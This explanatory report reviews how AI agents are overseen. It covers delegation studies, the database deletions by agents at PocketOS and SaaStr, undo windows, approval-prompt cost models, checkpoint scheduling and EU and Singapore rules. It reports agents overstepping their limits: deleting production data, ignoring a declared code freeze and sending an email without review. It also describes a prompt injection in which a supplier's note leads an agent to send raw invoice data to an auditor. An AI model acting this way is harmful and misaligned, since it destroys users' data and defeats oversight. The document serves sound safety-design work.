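Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results, which come from 20 people at one company, are hypotheses more than findings. But the study measured what people did with an agent on a substantial task, so it is more direct evidence about delegation than the quiz or the puzzles. It didn't measure whether delegating was the right choice, because nobody estimated what each person would have achieved alone.

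Participants' accounts of how they delegate were also a poor guide to what they did. Before the session, they rated how involved they usually are on a five-point scale, and the researchers later rated their actual involvement on the same scale. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain some of this gap, since the first rating concerned their normal work. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as Wheeler and colleagues', which ask people how much they would hand over. Someone who intends to stay in charge may hand over most of the decisions once the work is beyond them. One designer in the study explained, "as I don't know ... I will let AI do it."

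## Railway's 48-hour undo and other designs for safer delegation

Users who can't judge an agent's work, or don't look at it, are still better off if its mistakes are easy to reverse. After an agent deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026, the hosting company Railway gave all its customers 48 hours to undo that kind of deletion. In other designs, developers limit what an agent can change, or choose more carefully when it should stop and ask the user.

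### What Railway and Replit changed

Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that volumes deleted through the API can now be restored for 48 hours, the same as those deleted on its website. Abdelwahab also describes protections that Railway had already built, which PocketOS's agent bypassed by calling the API directly. Railway's own agent stages destructive operations, which take effect only when the user deploys them. Outside agents that connect through Railway's MCP server get only short-lived access.

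The undo window and the short-lived access work even if nobody is watching the agent as it works. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume in nine seconds, too fast for a supervisor to react. With the new delay, the deletion can be undone if somebody notices within two days, and PocketOS's customers noticed the next morning. Short-lived access expires without anyone revoking it. Staged changes do need the user to review them, but if the user never looks at the list, the changes don't take effect.

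The undo window still has gaps. It covers the deletion of a volume, but an agent with the database password could empty the tables inside the volume, and then only a backup would help. The window also expires after 48 hours, so if an agent deletes a rarely used archive on Friday afternoon, Railway erases it on Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back at work. And an undo doesn't protect against agents that can bypass it. For example, an app with the widest Gmail permission can delete emails permanently without moving them to the trash first.

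Replit went further after its agent deleted SaaStr's live data in July 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the company soon separated development from production data in all new applications. Replit now says its agent can't modify the production database. The agent works on the development database and can view live data only through a read-only copy.

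Changes to the database's structure still reach production when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but this one remaining human check is hard for someone who can't code. For example, if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, publishing deletes the column's data.

The separation also took time to reach older applications. Some that users had copied from one another shared a database until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026. Replit's restriction also presumably doesn't protect any outside database an application uses.

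HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company was working on a mode for planning and chat only. Lemkin had tried to get the same effect by declaring a code freeze, which the agent ignored. A planning mode is safer than a freeze only if the software withholds the tools for changing code and data, because the agent could also ignore an instruction to plan.

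### What an undo can't reach

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into three kinds. *Reversible* actions leave no trace once undone, such as ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted. *Compensatable* actions have an outside effect that a second action can offset, as when a cancellation follows a mistaken notification. *Irreversible* actions, such as settling a payment, can be neither undone nor offset. In practice, the cost of an undo and how long it stays available also matter.

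| Mistake | Remedy | Cost of the remedy | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a Railway volume | Undo the deletion | Downtime until then | 48 hours |
| Removing a Replit production database | Ask Replit's support staff | Downtime and a wait | Seven days |
| Damaging records in a Replit production database | Restore the whole database to an earlier moment | Newer data may disappear | Depends on the recovery period set |
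| Emailing the wrong message | Send a correction | Embarrassment or worse | A few seconds, if the mail program delays sending |
| Paying the wrong person | Ask for the money back | Fees, delay or the whole sum | Depends on the bank and the recipient |
| Leaking customers' data | None that recovers the data | – | – |

Undoing a change often becomes more disruptive as time passes. Replit warns that a restore affects the whole database, not just the damaged part. If a shop takes 40 orders an hour and discovers after eight hours that a faulty update has scrambled its prices, restoring the database could wipe out 320 orders. Someone would have to re-enter those orders or, instead of restoring, repair the prices by hand.

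A second email may correct a misunderstanding, but the recipient has still read the first one. A payment comes back only if someone agrees to return it. A company can make a leaked password worthless by changing it, but its customers can't change their dates of birth. For emails and payments, a product can borrow Railway's idea and delay the action. Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes would give the user time to notice a mistake, though that doesn't suit urgent messages. Leaks of data that can't be changed have to be prevented, for example by not giving the agent the data.

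Yang, Pu and colleagues also built a prototype, TaskVM, that labels each action by kind and offers to roll back those it can. In an automated test, it restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 attempts, while two ordinary agents failed in all 8 of theirs. In a separate study, 37 people compared TaskVM with a chat interface. The agent's results were the same in both, but people felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more. Some of that extra trust makes sense, because a reversible mistake does less harm. But two of the six rollbacks failed, and users who delegate riskier work because they expect to be able to undo it need to know when they can't.

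### The email that went out without a preview

People seem to care a good deal about whether they can take an action back before others see it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

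| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first, and all 20 students raised this when asked what was confusing or risky about the task. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, and still thought it should have stopped for review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval. A milder version appeared in the planning task, where eight students were surprised that the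 agent had saved a file.

The email task also had the lowest success rating, so weaker emails may explain some of the lost trust. Weaker emails are a less convincing explanation for the demand for approval, which was almost two points higher than on any other task.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility and visibility to other people matter more than high stakes, because students were relaxed about the assignment file even though a wrong submission could cost them a grade. But the agent only recommended a file, so the students were comparing an action with a piece of advice. They might have wanted approval just as much if the agent had uploaded the assignment. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these influences.

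With 20 students, the average trust of 3.10 is uncertain by about 0.4 either way. All the students did the tasks in the same order and used one version of one agent. They knew far more about computers than most people. Pochampally and colleagues expect others to be more cautious, but people who don't know what an agent can do to their files might be less cautious.

People who want approval for risky actions may still delegate them. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) observed people who could manage a website's content either by hand or through an assistant. The type of task (creating, reading, updating or deleting content) had no significant effect on whether they delegated it. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use of the assistant. Users may not hold back the riskier tasks themselves, which is a reason to have the product pause before sending.

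### When a prompt is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has a probability *q* of being harmful. Let *c* be the chance that the user would catch the harm if asked, and *L* the loss if the action goes ahead. A prompt prevents the loss only if the action is harmful and the user notices, so it pays when

q × c × L > cost of the prompt

The cost of a prompt includes the time it takes to read it and return to other work. With q = 0.01 and L = 1,000, a prompt that costs 2 is worthwhile if the user catches more than 20% of harmful actions. It saves 9 on average for a user who catches 90%, but only 1.36 for one who catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

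If the user wrongly refuses one harmless action in ten and each refusal wastes 20, every prompt wastes about 2 more on average. The attentive user should still see the prompt, but the break-even point rises to 40%.

An undo reduces L. If someone notices the harm in time in 95% of cases and restoration costs 20, the expected loss from a harmful action falls from 1,000 to 69 (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000). Asking even the attentive user then saves only 0.62. A product with a dependable undo should therefore stop asking about the actions it covers. Users would then have more attention for prompts about emails and payments.

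Each prompt also lowers c for the others, because a user who has approved fifty harmless requests has learned that approving is usually right and sees no reward for reading carefully. Suppose a user who sees 20 prompts a day like the one above catches 30% of harmful actions, and a 21st prompt would lower this to 29%. The new prompt saves 2.9 and costs 2, but missing slightly more at the other 20 prompts costs another 2, so the user ends up worse off by 1.1.

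*Oversight Has a Capacity* also considers attackers who flood the reviewer with requests so that a dangerous one gets through. A product designer should add prompts first for the actions where q × L is highest, and stop when another prompt would do more harm than good. The weak point is the software's estimate of q. If the software wrongly rates a harmful action as safe, the user never sees that action.

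### How often to stop during a long task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) use more detailed mathematics to study the related problem of when an agent should pause during a task with many steps. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents. The participants usually checked the final result. If it was wrong, they read from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

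If each step is right with probability p, the first error after a checkpoint comes at step m with probability p^(m−1) × (1 − p). For each possible next checkpoint, the model adds the time to confirm the result there to the expected time to find an error and redo the work. It works backwards from the last step to find the schedule that minimises the total.

In their online shopping task, the agent had eight steps of 20 seconds each and got each one right 87.5% of the time, so only about 34% of attempts would be error-free. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. A check after the fourth step would halve that time but interrupt the user once more.

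Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people with simulated agents. It cut average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a check only at the end to 229 seconds. Completion time fell by about 29% when the error came early, but rose by 4.5% when it came late because of the extra checks. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted the work.

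The true saving is probably smaller. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but by the model's figures, about a third of tasks would contain none. Extra checks on those tasks would only add time. Waiting for the agent also made up 78% of the total time, and outside a laboratory people can do something else while they wait.

The model also counts only time, so it treats permanently deleting a file as no worse than choosing the wrong colour if both take equally long to redo. It assumes that a user who checks a step always sees whether it is right (c = 1), but in the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

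The schedule therefore suits long, repetitive jobs where an error mainly means redoing the work, such as editing a batch of photographs, while the q × c × L rule is better for single actions with lasting effects. An agent that plans a trip might need both, with occasional checks while it compares hotels and a compulsory one before it pays. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

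A good schedule of checks can still annoy people. Participants expected few checks on a shopping list because the task looked trivial, although agents often failed at it.

### What to show the user

The other way to make a prompt pay is to raise c by helping the user recognise a harmful action.

*Plan review* seems better at preventing problems than at helping people catch them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could tell that the moment called for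 judgement. Participants didn't rate any one arrangement best on every measure.

Plan editing gave He and colleagues less encouraging results, but their currency plan shows how a *dry run* could help. In a dry run, software works out the effects of the agent's actions without carrying them out. Here it would have listed one trade instead of the two in the plan, and a missing trade is much easier to notice than a flaw in how the assistant turned steps into actions.

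Railway's staged changes are a simple form of dry run, and Replit lets users try a new version on a temporary copy of the live application. Neither company reports how many mistakes users catch this way. A dry run can't show how a professor will react to an email.

*Approval by consequence* means telling the user what an action would bring about, given everything the agent has done so far. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but a consequence statement tells the user that the attachment contains data from the raw rows.

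Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 44 |
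| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement itself may have helped. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

Suppose a user gets 100 requests, one of them harmful. At these rates, replacing the short description with the fullest prompt raises the chance of stopping the harmful one from 45% to 76%, but the user spends almost half an hour more on the prompts and refuses about 14 harmless actions instead of 8. Real users would probably refuse less often than this, since half of the requests in the experiment were harmful. Prompts this thorough make sense only for a few consequential actions a day.

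Hossain and colleagues also let the software that traces these consequences block actions by itself. In a separate test with one agent, this cut the share of harmful effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%. Software that can recognise forbidden results that reliably should probably block them itself instead of asking a tired person to do it.

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in 2021 with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately got the advice with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more.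 A comparable design for an agent might require the user to type the recipient and the amount before a payment, but people would soon switch it off if every action required a step like this.

Making agents easier to supervise doesn't guarantee better supervision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned record of an agent's actions. The new record helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

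### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. It wouldn't normally cover an agent that tidies a mailbox or maintains a small company's website. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

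Article 14, as reproduced by INNOQ, requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and monitor it. As activemind.legal explains, they must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

An undo window helps people reverse an output, and staged changes give them a chance to disregard one. Neither would be enough alone, because someone must also be able to monitor the system and stop it. A stop command like OpenClaw's, which works only with certain wordings, would be hard to defend. A company also couldn't rely only on a model that approves actions in the user's place, because the Act requires human oversight.

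An ordinary permission prompt might fit the wording better than an undo window, even if users catch few of the dangerous actions. It is unclear whether that counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own bias. Awareness is also a weak safeguard, since the participants in the flight simulator knew that the software would miss faults and still overlooked them. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

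Singapore's voluntary guidelines deal specifically with agents and fit these designs better. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, including permanent deletions, payments and outgoing messages. IMDA says approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. It also prefers access controls to instructions in a prompt, and recommends that the system refuse an action by default if the approver can't be reached.

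In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos divides internal IT requests in a way that roughly tracks how reversible the actions are. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to production and security.

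Replit's ban on changing live data follows IMDA's advice closely. Railway's delay follows it only partly, because nobody has to approve the final erasure when the 48 hours run out. Railway could fix this by asking the owner to confirm before it permanently erases a production volume.

IMDA also advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very fast answers may mean reviewers are approving without reading. Both signs are ambiguous. A careful reviewer of a reliable agent will rarely reject anything, and participants in Hossain and colleagues' study decided faster with the consequence statement than with the log, without approving more harmful requests. A company would learn more by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose.
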